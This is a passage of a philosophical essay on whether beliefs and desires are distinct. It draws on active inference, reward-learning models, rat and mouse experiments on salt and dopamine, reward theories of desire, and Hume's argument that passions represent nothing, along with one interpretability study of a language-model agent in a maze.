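This is the same pattern as with salt and fruit at the fork, and here the resemblance is exact. If we take the logarithm of each expected probability as a utility, warmth is worth −0.11 and cold −2.30. Staying then has an expected utility of −1.86 and moving −0.54. The difference, 1.32, is also the difference between the risks.

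The two rules can lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose that going indoors would certainly make the agent warm, and that its senses are perfectly reliable, so ambiguity is zero throughout. Going indoors has a risk of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for moving, so the agent prefers an 80% chance of warmth to a certainty. It gives up some warmth for an outcome that will teach it something. If it expected warmth with a probability of 0.99, it would go indoors. Active inference therefore includes curiosity in the score, while an ordinary expected-utility calculation leaves curiosity out unless the information is useful later or the agent also values learning.

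### The dark room

An agent that only avoided surprise would apparently do best to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces this idea to the mathematician David Mumford, who remarked in 1992 that a cortex able to predict the world perfectly would be in a state like nirvana. Mumford did not mean this as an objection, but others have used it as one, because animals play and explore.

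Friston responded in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a dialogue with the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark. He argued that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. A dark room where very little happens is surprising to a creature whose model predicts light and activity. The formula for risk gives the same result. For an agent that expects light with a probability of 0.9, a room that is certain to be dark has a risk of 2.30. For a cave animal that expects darkness with the same probability, the risk is 0.11.

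The answer works, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on what the agent expects. Thornton illustrates this with four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first bumps into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the edge. The second finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects fine textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four follow the same rule, but they behave differently because they assign different probabilities.

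Friston replies that evolution selects among such models, so an animal's expectations suit the way it lives. That is a reasonable account of where the expectations come from, but evolution also explains where hunger comes from, and that doesn't make hunger a belief. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of an innate prior belief, but Hume would have called that aversion a passion.

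Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the problem by pointing out that people ride rollercoasters, read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answered that exploring causes more surprise now but allows better predictions later. This explains a good deal of curiosity, but it is less convincing for two cases that Sun and Firestone raise in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). In one, a person replays a favourite song they know by heart. In the other, a terminally ill patient finally takes the trip she has always dreamed of, though she will have little time to use what she learns.

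Sun and Firestone also imagine that the room has a thermostat and a drip that supplies exactly the right nutrients. Most people would still leave. If the theory's explanation is that they expect friends and mountain hikes, it needs a different explanation for an ascetic, who expects solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone think the list of expectations has then become a list of the person's desires.

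### Is the expectation a belief?

Suppose the agent in the warmth example can only stay or move, and it forecasts warmth with a probability of 0.2 if it stays and 0.8 if it moves. Its overall credence that it will be warm must then lie between 0.2 and 0.8, however likely it thinks it is to move. If it also had a credence of 0.9 that it would be warm on that same occasion, it would contradict itself.

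A defender of the theory could say that the 0.9 describes how often a creature of this kind is warm, rather than what will happen next, but a belief about that should still respond to evidence. After a long winter the creature would come to expect cold, and according to the formula it would then avoid warmth. Real animals that have been cold for months still seek out warm places. So the 0.9 must not change with the evidence, and since it also causes the agent to act, it has the direction of fit of a desire.

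In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) suggest that the protection might be high precision, where precision is the weight a prediction carries against conflicting signals. They hold that goals are predictions with high precision. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth, others become precise through habit, and people pick up still others from parents and friends. They have no fixed ranking, which would help to explain how someone can go on hunger strike. This is a useful account of how a prediction could work as a goal, but it needs a difference between predictions that give way to evidence and predictions that make the agent act. That is most of what Humeans mean by the difference between belief and desire.

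A confident prediction doesn't always work as a goal. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who is going out for the evening and, knowing himself, predicts that he will drink too much. So he takes less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If people acted to make their predictions come true, he would drink more, and his friends, who now predict it too, would encourage him. The usual explanation for his precautions is that he believes he will drink too much but doesn't want to.

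Expected free energy can handle this case. The man forecasts that he will probably drink too much if he takes all his cash, but he "expects" in the other sense to stay fairly sober, so taking less cash has the lower risk. The objection therefore seems decisive only against a theory with one kind of prediction.

Klein's criticism also targets the simpler theory. In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he writes that its toolkit contains "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", which makes it hard to explain why anyone does anything. His 2018 paper adds a problem that his colleague Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out. In most versions of the theory, what we perceive is our best current prediction. If a prediction of the goal also made us act, a hungry person would have to hallucinate a meal to go and get one. Klein concludes that attempts to solve the dark-room problem in this way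 either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. He thinks Friston's more general principle might avoid this criticism, but only as an idealised description that leaves open how real animals are motivated.

Many defenders of active inference now agree that the theory needs something like desire. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) distinguish models of how the body carries out a movement from models of how an agent decides what to do. They argue that the decision models contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, even though these terms have the mathematical form of probabilities. In the warmth example, C(o) is such a term. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about measuring agency in AI systems, says that preferences encode what an agent "wants" and beliefs encode what it takes to be true.

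A comparison in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) shows that an agent without those preferences can still minimise free energy, but only by working out what is causing its sensations. Such an agent is a fair model of someone in a laboratory who reports which way a cloud of dots is moving and doesn't care about the answer, but it would be a poor model of an animal looking for food.

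The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, gives the related example of getting out of bed. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, meaning that it attracts him, it stays in his mind and he probably gets up. If the thought has negative valence, another replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed. His model of the world can represent getting up and staying in bed equally well, so its ability to predict does not explain which one he does.

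Friston could answer that Byrnes can picture two futures while expecting one more than the other, and that he may be quite sure he will get up. But this confidence presumably rests on what Byrnes knows about himself, including that he doesn't want to be late for work, so it can hardly be what gets him up. If Friston answers instead that Byrnes's *preferred* future includes getting up, then the two disagree mainly about how the brain represents preferences.

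Friston, Adams and Montague cite a theorem that different mixtures of belief and value can produce the same decisions, so they might reply that the choice of words doesn't matter. Suppose two men carry umbrellas. One gives rain a probability of 0.5 and would mind a soaking to degree 10. The other gives rain a probability of 0.1 and would mind a soaking to degree 50. Both have an expected loss of 5 if they leave the umbrella at home, so someone who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. But beliefs and values respond differently to new information. A reliable forecast of sunshine would greatly lower the first man's probability of rain, and it wouldn't make either man mind a soaking less.

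### Do an agent's goals decide which facts it represents?

The umbrella example assumes that both men divide the possibilities into rain and no rain before they ask how much they mind. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward, usually works in the same order. A designer specifies the states the system can tell apart, such as the positions of pieces on a chessboard, and then assigns rewards to some of them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that in people and animals, goals help determine which states are told apart in the first place. Someone crossing a busy road needs to keep track of the pedestrian signal. If she is hailing a taxi on the same road, she needs to know which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

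Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. On this view, various objects count as cups because a thirsty person can drink from them. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that rank equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose.

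Amir and colleagues give the example of six routes from a person's home to a park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one state, since any of them gets her there. If she also wants coffee on the way, they fall into two states, the routes that pass her favourite café and the routes that don't. Learning then means changing her behaviour until the experiences it produces come close to a state she prefers. They measure the distance between those experiences and the preferred state with a divergence much like the one in the risk term.

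The paper predicts that agents of this kind would learn some tasks faster than agents that learn from reward, such as when a rat must visit several places in order, within certain times, before it gets food. It also predicts that brain areas thought to represent either states or values will turn out to represent both together. In some recordings, cells in the hippocampus that map an animal's surroundings respond more to places where it has a goal, which fits this second prediction. But the paper offers only a framework and a worked calculation, with no experiment comparing the framework with its rivals.

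The proposal is plausible as a claim about attention and memory, since no animal can represent everything and it makes sense to keep the distinctions that matter to it. It weakens Hume's division less than it first appears to, because the mathematics uses one function for the probability of each observation after each action and a separate ranking of which distributions are better. The woman distinguishes the routes that pass the café because she wants coffee, but her wish has no effect on which routes those are, and if she is wrong about one of them, she will arrive at the park without coffee.

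It does suggest that a limited agent cannot first collect all the facts and then consult its values. If the woman's old goal led her to store the six routes as a single item, "ways to the park", she will not know which one to take when she suddenly wants coffee.

To explain where goals come from, Amir and colleagues suggest that agents choose goals that divide experience into states they can reach. In the opening, a chess player does better to aim for control of the centre than for checkmate, because she cannot yet plan all the way to it. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still needs a standard for which ways of dividing experience are desirable. Being able to reach a goal is useful whatever the goal is, so reachability may narrow the choice, but it would not decide between tea and coffee when both are available.

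### Beliefs and choices in a language-model agent

If goals and facts are mixed together inside an agent, researchers may have trouble measuring them separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model. The model moved through a 9 × 9 grid maze drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

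The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. They used the probes to identify where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that uses an agent's choices to give each state a value, so that its moves look like attempts to reach better states. They did this twice, once for moves they made the model choose immediately and once for moves it chose after reasoning.

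They then calculated a "belief–action gap", the estimated value the model gave up by not making the best move given its estimated beliefs.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position read correctly, in states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Moves predicted by the estimated values, in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |
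| Belief–action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the probes predicted its position less accurately. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the fit did not improve simply because the model had a clearer idea of where it was.

The estimates of the model's values are less reliable than the estimates of its beliefs. With four possible moves, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so values that predict 29% or even 45% of moves are rather weak evidence of what the model was after. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and the later ones matched the moves better, which could shrink the gap by itself. The two estimates were also not fully independent, because the researchers calculated the values from the same kind of activations that the probes read. Finally, inverse reinforcement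 learning has the umbrella problem, since it may mistake a confused model's wrong turn for a preference.

Other results depend less on those values. The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the cases where they also asked it about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall although it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. In a related experiment with a maze of four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 96.0% of moves correctly when trained on the best moves, compared with 45.4% when trained on the agent's own. The activations contained enough information to pick out the best moves, but the agent often made other ones.

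This resembles the problem of Carroll's Tortoise more than a conflict between belief and desire. An agent can have the relevant information, and perhaps a goal that the information serves, and still fail to connect the two. The study cannot show whether the model has anything we should call a desire, and Okcu and colleagues say they use words such as "belief" and "preference" only for what they measured. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the goal square is now worthless and see whether its moves change while the probes still detect the same map.

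## How do animals compute what things are worth to them?

Experimenters can run a test of this kind on animals by changing only how much an animal needs a food.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, points out that the environment does not assign values even to food or water. Salt has a chemical composition and effects on the body, but nothing outside the animal makes it good or bad. On Dayan's view, evolution has presumably given animals internal mechanisms that assign these values, and the mechanisms favour things that helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce.

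In theories of learning, a reward is the signal a learning system uses to score an outcome as good or bad when it occurs. Everyday English calls the food itself the reward, but something in the animal has to do the scoring. A value estimate is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. For example, drinking sugar water produces a reward, and the animal learns to predict that reward when it sees the bottle.

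According to the standard theory, temporal-difference learning, each outcome corrects the estimate a little. When a single cue comes before a single outcome, the rule is

new V = V + α × (r − V)

Here V is the cue's value estimate, r is the reward that followed and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error. There is good evidence that some neurons in the midbrain signal this error by releasing more or less of the chemical dopamine.

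Suppose a lever always comes before a taste with a reward of −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The lever's value estimate starts at 0, falls to −0.1 after one pairing and reaches about −0.99 after fifty. If the taste then becomes pleasant, with a reward of +1, the estimate stays at −0.99 until the animal tastes it again, and it takes seven of these new tastings to rise above zero. An animal that learned only this way would keep avoiding the lever for some time after it had good reason to approach it.

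### A lever that rats learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats can do better. They trained 12 rats with three levers. When the first lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube squirted water into the rat's mouth that was about three times as salty as the sea, saltier than rats will usually drink. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

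One night the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day they saw the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar. When the salt lever first appeared that day, they approached it and soon began sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. All of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to where the lever would appear before it came out. The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

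Until then, the rats had always found water this salty disgusting. When the experimenters gave it to them again later that day, the rats mostly responded with the tongue movements they make to sweet tastes. Over 80% of them had already made such movements when the lever appeared by itself, and tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. Some days later, when their sodium had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted such a strong solution since the test.

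The experimenters also looked for signs of recent activity in the brains of 21 other rats. The lever and the sodium shortage together produced large increases in several regions involved in motivation, especially the nucleus accumbens. These results are less secure than the behavioural ones because so few rats were split among four conditions. For example, the paper's summary lists the orbitofrontal cortex among these regions, but the increase there was not statistically significant.

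### What changed in the rats?

The rats learned nothing new about the lever between the last training session and the test. It still signalled the same salty water, and they must have remembered this, since they approached it and not the lever that predicted nothing. But they now valued the taste differently, so each rat was like one of the two agents at the fork before the injections and like the other afterwards.

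Robinson and Berridge infer that the rats remembered the saltiness itself, as well as any memory of how unpleasant it was. When the lever reappeared, the rats' brains worked out the value of that taste from the body's current state. A rat that had stored only "this lever is bad" could not have done this.

The value of other cues can change in the same way. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats short of sodium have sought out and drunk sour or bitter liquids that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even when the liquids no longer contained salt and the rats had not tasted any since their sodium fell.

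Rats don't always manage this. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt did not perform it more when short of sodium until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue, such as the lever, makes the difference. If so, a rat values things in more than one way, and its choice of actions may depend on an out-of-date estimate while its response to a cue does not.

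Robinson and Berridge model the instant change by adding log κ to the learned value. The factor κ is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, which adds nothing, and it grows when a new state makes the cue more attractive. With a learned value of −1, a κ of about 7.4 gives +1. The other two levers became no more attractive, so κ cannot have grown for every cue. The formula represents the increase in a salt cue's attractiveness during a sodium shortage, but it doesn't explain why the shortage favours salt.

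### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer an explanation. Bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar, sodium and so on close to certain levels, or set points. An animal's drive is the distance between its current state and these set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

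r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the state of the body, K is the change the outcome makes to it, and D is the distance from the set point. For example, an animal might have a sodium set point of 100 and receive a dose of salt that raises its sodium level by 8.

| Level before | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| 96 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

The same dose is good, indifferent or bad depending only on the animal.

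In the full model, the distance for each need is raised to a power n, and the drive is the m-th root of their sum. With n = 4 and m = 2, the dose of salt is worth 96 to an animal at level 90 and 256 to one at level 80, so salt is worth more to an animal that needs it more. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another, as in Keramati and Gutkin's remark that people don't play chess on an empty stomach. If the animal at level 90 is also 10 units short of water, the salt is worth only about 41.

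They prove that an animal that maximizes this reward over time also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. Without that discounting, gains and losses would cancel out, so an animal that nearly died of thirst and then recovered would receive the same total reward as one that had never been thirsty.

This definition of reward largely avoids the circularity that Friston, Adams and Montague objected to, because physiologists can measure an animal's sodium without observing its choices.

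Food takes time to reach the blood, but animals respond to its taste at once. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate what food or drink will do to the body. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain why animals like saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. Their liking for saccharin raises the question of whether a reward signal can be mistaken.

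Some evidence suggests that the brain scores salt in this way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste reduced the activity of dopamine neurons below its normal level in rats that had enough sodium. In rats short of sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar had. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, simulated animals that followed Keramati and Gutkin's rule consumed less salt as they approached their set point, and any salt beyond that point produced a negative prediction error.

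### How could a lever change value at once?

The rats in the salt experiment responded to a lever before they had tasted anything, so they also needed a link between lever and salt that the state of the body could act on. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple one. An animal learns a separate value estimate for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, by the ordinary learning rule. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight for its current need and adds up the results:

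V(x) = Σ mᵢ × Vᵢ(x)

Here x is the situation, Vᵢ is the estimate for rewards of type i, and mᵢ is the weight on that type.

For example, the salt lever might predict 1 unit of salt and no sugar, and the sugar lever 1 unit of sugar and no salt. If the weights are −1 for salt and +1 for sugar, the levers are worth −1 and +1. When the animal runs short of sodium, the weight on salt changes to +1, so the salt lever is immediately worth +1. The sugar lever's value and the learned estimates stay the same. When Millidge and colleagues simulated the salt experiment, an agent using ordinary temporal-difference learning still avoided the salt lever, while one using this method approached it at once, as the rats did.

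This result depends partly on the model's assumption that rats track salt separately even when they don't need it. Millidge and colleagues think this tracking is innate because salt is so important to the body. That is plausible for salt, but the model implies that an animal couldn't instantly revalue a cue for a nutrient it didn't track separately. Experimenters could test this.

An animal could produce the same behaviour with more elaborate methods, either by learning what leads to what and planning ahead, or by storing how often each situation leads to every other. In a simulated room of 36 squares containing three kinds of object, the second of these methods needed 1,296 numbers, while the method of Millidge and colleagues needed 108.

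Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate estimates in recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that had learned which pictures meant juice and which meant banana. In seven of the neurons, the value of the coming reward affected the response to a different degree for juice than for banana. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single monkey. An earlier experiment with rats is closer to the salt experiment. After the rats had eaten their fill of one of two rewards, the lever for that reward triggered less dopamine than the other lever on the first trial, before the lever had delivered that reward again.

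### Wanting and liking

*Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice that researchers had genetically altered so that their dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped eating. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than ordinary mice. According to *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents*, animals that have lost most of the dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, can starve without such treatment.

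Yet Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without dopamine*, found that mice without dopamine still chose sugar water or saccharin over plain water. They started drinking the sweet liquids less often than ordinary mice, but once they started, they licked faster and for longer. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) comments on an experiment in which caffeine made such mice active enough to explore a T-shaped maze. When L-dopa later restored their dopamine, they showed that they had learned where the food was.

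Kent Berridge, who worked on the salt experiment, explains such findings by distinguishing "wanting" from "liking". Liking is the immediate pleasure of a reward, and wanting is how strongly a reward or a cue for it drives behaviour. Researchers measure liking in animals by their facial expressions, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, by Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) and Berridge (2024), describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but their expressions were normal when sugar water entered their mouths. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), mice with 70% more dopamine than usual between their neurons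 wanted sweet food more without liking it more.

People can also want something without liking it. Terry Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to feel, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, while insisting they were trying both equally.

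Cannon and Palmiter suggest that dopamine-deficient mice have a more general problem with goal-directed behaviour, rather than a specific lack of wanting. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that, when given soft food, these mice went to eat about as often as ordinary mice even 72 hours after their last dose of L-dopa, although they ate less overall. Difficulty eating hard pellets may therefore be part of their problem.

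Even so, a simple theory of belief and desire has trouble explaining these animals. A mouse that knows where the sugar is and prefers it to water, but seldom goes to drink it, has the belief and seems to have at least part of the desire. Its preference is already a valuation, but something else is needed to make the mouse go and drink.

Dayan suggests why animals might need both. An animal learns how nourishing a food is only after digesting it, and by then it has done many other things that might have been responsible. The pleasure of the taste provides an early estimate of the food's worth, which digestion later corrects. In his simulation, a very sweet food with no nutritional value quickly became attractive and then lost all its value. A nourishing food that wasn't sweet gained value slowly and ended up worth the most. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared foods in quite this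 way.

### How could any reasoner store its values?

In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock asked the more general question of how any reasoner, human or machine, could compute what things are worth to it. He describes an agent that forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as those beliefs represent it, makes plans to change the world to its liking, acts on those plans, and then repeats the cycle.

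Economists often start from preferences, which people can report more easily than numbers. Pollock argues that a real agent could not store its values as a ranking of everything it might prefer. Suppose 150 simple features of a situation matter to the agent. A ranking must include their combinations. He calculates that it would need at least 2^300 entries, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. If the agent instead stores a number for each feature and adds the numbers when it needs to, it needs only about 300 entries.

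A ranking can't be added up in this way. If an agent ranks salt above sugar and sugar above shade, the ranking doesn't determine whether it would prefer salt or sugar and shade together. Sugar and shade together are worth more than salt if salt, sugar and shade have values of 10, 6 and 5, but less if the values are 10, 3 and 2.

The values of some features don't simply add up. Vanilla ice cream is worth much less straight after a dill pickle, for example, so Pollock has the agent store the values of such combinations separately. When a value depends on a continuous quantity, the agent can store a formula instead of a fixed number. Keramati and Gutkin's rule similarly makes the value of salt depend on the animal's sodium level.

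Pollock's calculation makes a strong case against stored rankings, but it doesn't show that brains add up numbers. It also assumes most features contribute independently to value, but in the example of the thirsty animal, a shortage of water more than halved the value of salt. If many needs interact like this, the agent will have to store more exceptions or use a more complicated formula.

### Is a desire an expectation of reward?

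Some philosophers have tried to explain desire in terms of this machinery. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2014 that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the sense that getting it would trigger this kind of learning. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. He has a desire in the broad sense of the word, but many people feel that he doesn't really *want* the radios on. One attraction of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is that it implies he doesn't want them on.

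Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, thinks the original theory identifies desires with the wrong part of the reward system. The system computes both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects, and Pober identifies desires with the expectation. He gives the example of Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer craves a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but finds it far too sweet when he bites into it. According to the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate bar.

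Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober grants that this is possible but thinks it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer had one that disappointed him. This disagreement affects how we judge addiction, in which the brain keeps predicting more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder count this as an error in prediction, not a desire, and argue that it can make addicts less responsible for what they do. Pober's theory counts the inflated prediction as the desire itself.

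The salt experiment is hard for the revised theory to explain. In Pober's description of the reward system, signals from inside the body help determine the reward being received, while the expected reward depends on the recorded values of things the animal has met before. The rats had had only bad experiences with the salty water, so they should have expected something bad and not wanted it, yet they ran to the lever and nibbled it. The theory can avoid this wrong prediction if expected reward also depends on the body's current needs, as in the model of Millidge and colleagues.

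In the revised theory, desires still depend on the agent's own reward system, though they may seem to be beliefs because an expectation of reward can be too high, as Homer's was. Homer expected a reward from his own reward system, and a creature without one would have no such reward to expect. Mice without dopamine raise a different problem for both theories. Schroeder identified the reward system with a dopamine circuit in the brain, but these mice still preferred sugar. A defender could say that the mice liked the sugar but did not desire it.

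### Did the rats just learn something about their bodies?

A critic of Hume might say that the rats did learn a new fact, about themselves rather than the lever, when their bodies signalled that they were short of sodium. This fact, together with what they already knew about the lever, might have been enough to make them approach it.

The experimenters also knew both of these facts, and presumably the lever didn't attract them. People can also learn about their own deficiencies without feeling any appetite, which answers the objection that the shortage wasn't the experimenters' own. A woman whose blood test shows that she is short of iron may have no craving for liver, and if she eats some anyway, it is because she cares about her health. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal with a sodium level of 90 gains 8 from the dose of salt if its set point is 100, but another with the same level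 loses 8 if its set point is 80, even though both could have exactly the same information about their sodium.

The critic could instead say that the body's signal amounts to a belief that salt would now be *good*. The experiment can't rule this out, because a rat moved by this new belief would behave just like one that simply began to want salt. But the experiment does show that such a belief would have to change with the state of the body while everything the rat had learned about the lever stayed the same.

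Another objection appeals to evolution. Animals need sodium to live, and natural selection has favoured those that seek it when they run short, so the mechanism seems to respond to something that really is good for the animal rather than to an arbitrary preference. This is a good explanation of why rats have the mechanism, but they still need it in order to seek sodium. A rat born without it would need sodium just as much but would have no tendency to approach the lever. Similarly, the mice without dopamine needed to eat and could learn where food was, but this was not enough to keep them alive. These cases leave open whether the fit between such signals and an animal's needs makes anything good independently of the animal.

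In a version of the idea that Dayan describes, evolution may have given animals a rough internal estimate of something like their life expectancy. Changes in the body that raise the estimate would act as rewards, and changes that lower it would act as punishments. The estimate would be a prediction that could be right or wrong, but it would guide behaviour only because the animal is built to do what raises it. An actuary, by contrast, can estimate a stranger's life expectancy accurately without doing anything to lengthen it.

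## Can a valuation be true or false?

An actuary who estimates a stranger's life expectancy can get it wrong. If she also hopes that he lives a long time, it is much less clear that her hope could be wrong in the same sense. Hume thought it could not, because he held that hopes, desires and other passions are neither true nor false. He offered this as a separate argument that reason cannot oppose the passions. The argument does not depend on whether beliefs can move people, so it could succeed even if his claims about motivation fail.

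### Hume's argument from representation

The argument appears in Book 2 of the *Treatise* and again in Book 3. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A state is true or false only if it represents something, because truth is agreement with what is represented.
2. A passion does not represent anything.
3. So a passion is neither true nor false.
4. Reason deals only with truth and falsehood, so it can neither oppose a passion nor support one.

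The belief that a shop is open agrees with the facts if the shop is open. Hume says a passion is "an original existence", which means that, unlike an idea, it does not copy anything. Someone who remembers a red scarf has a faint picture of the red she saw, and the picture may or may not match the scarf. If she is angry, her anger is simply a state she is in. Hume writes that when he is angry, he has "no more a reference to any other object" than when he is thirsty, sick or over five feet tall.

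If the argument works, it proves not only that reason cannot choose our goals, but also that we make no mistake when our beliefs fail to change our desires. Millgram imagines wanting a persimmon and then realising that it is unripe and will taste chalky. Most people would stop wanting it, but on his reading of Hume, someone who still wanted it would not be making a mistake, since a desire has nothing to be mistaken about. Someone who wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator and feels no inclination to fetch it would not be making a mistake either.

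In Book 3, Hume uses the argument against the idea that wrongdoing is a kind of falsehood. Actions, like passions, represent nothing, so they cannot be false. They can cause false beliefs, as when a passer-by sees a man through a window with his neighbour's wife and takes her for the man's own wife. But the man is not trying to deceive anyone, and the passer-by's mistake is not what makes adultery wrong. Hume adds that falsehood has no degrees, so if wrongness were falsehood, a wrong concerning an apple would be as bad as one concerning a kingdom. These are good objections to identifying wrongness with falsehood, but they leave open whether *judgements* about wrongness are true or false, since a true judgement can be about a small wrong or a terrible one.

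### Anger is anger at someone

The premise that passions represent nothing is the weak point. People are angry *at* someone, usually *about* something, and even thirst, which Hume compares to anger, is thirst for a drink. Qu's *The Simple Duality* quotes Annette Baier, who called Hume's passage about anger "one very silly paragraph", and Robert Fogelin, who called it a "disaster". The passage also seems to contradict the rest of Book 2, where Hume says that the object of pride is always oneself and the object of hatred is always another person.

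Galvagni (*Where is the Fury?*, 2021) points out that Hume defines anger as a desire for the misery of a person one hates. This definition does not fit ordinary anger very well. Galvagni's mother was furious whenever the school suspended his brother, but she never wanted him to be miserable. Her anger seems to have included the thought that he had misbehaved. If the school had suspended the wrong boy, she would presumably have felt her anger was a mistake.

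Several interpreters have tried to defend the premise by weakening it. Qu distinguishes being directed at something from representing it. For Hume, a state represents a thing only if it resembles the thing and derives from it. Anger at John is directed at John but does not resemble him. Don Garrett and others say that anger at John is a feeling accompanied by an idea of John, and that the idea directs the anger at him. Qu objects that this makes the connection between a passion and its object accidental, whereas Hume calls it "absolutely impossible" for pride to have any object but oneself. Galvagni suggests that Hume describes passions in two ways, by their causes and objects and by how they feel, and that the notorious passage describes only the feeling. Nobody could convey the feeling of anger to a creature that had never been angry, just as nobody could describe red to someone who had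 never seen it.

These readings make Hume more consistent, but several still rely on his theory that representing is a kind of copying. In *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*, Cottrell (2021) argues that this theory conflicts with what Hume says about sympathy. When we see that a friend is grieving, we form an idea of grief, which becomes so lively that we feel grief ourselves. Our grief derives from the idea and closely resembles it, so it should count as a copy and therefore as a representation. Yet Hume says no passion represents anything. Cottrell also argues that Hume abandoned the argument in his later works.

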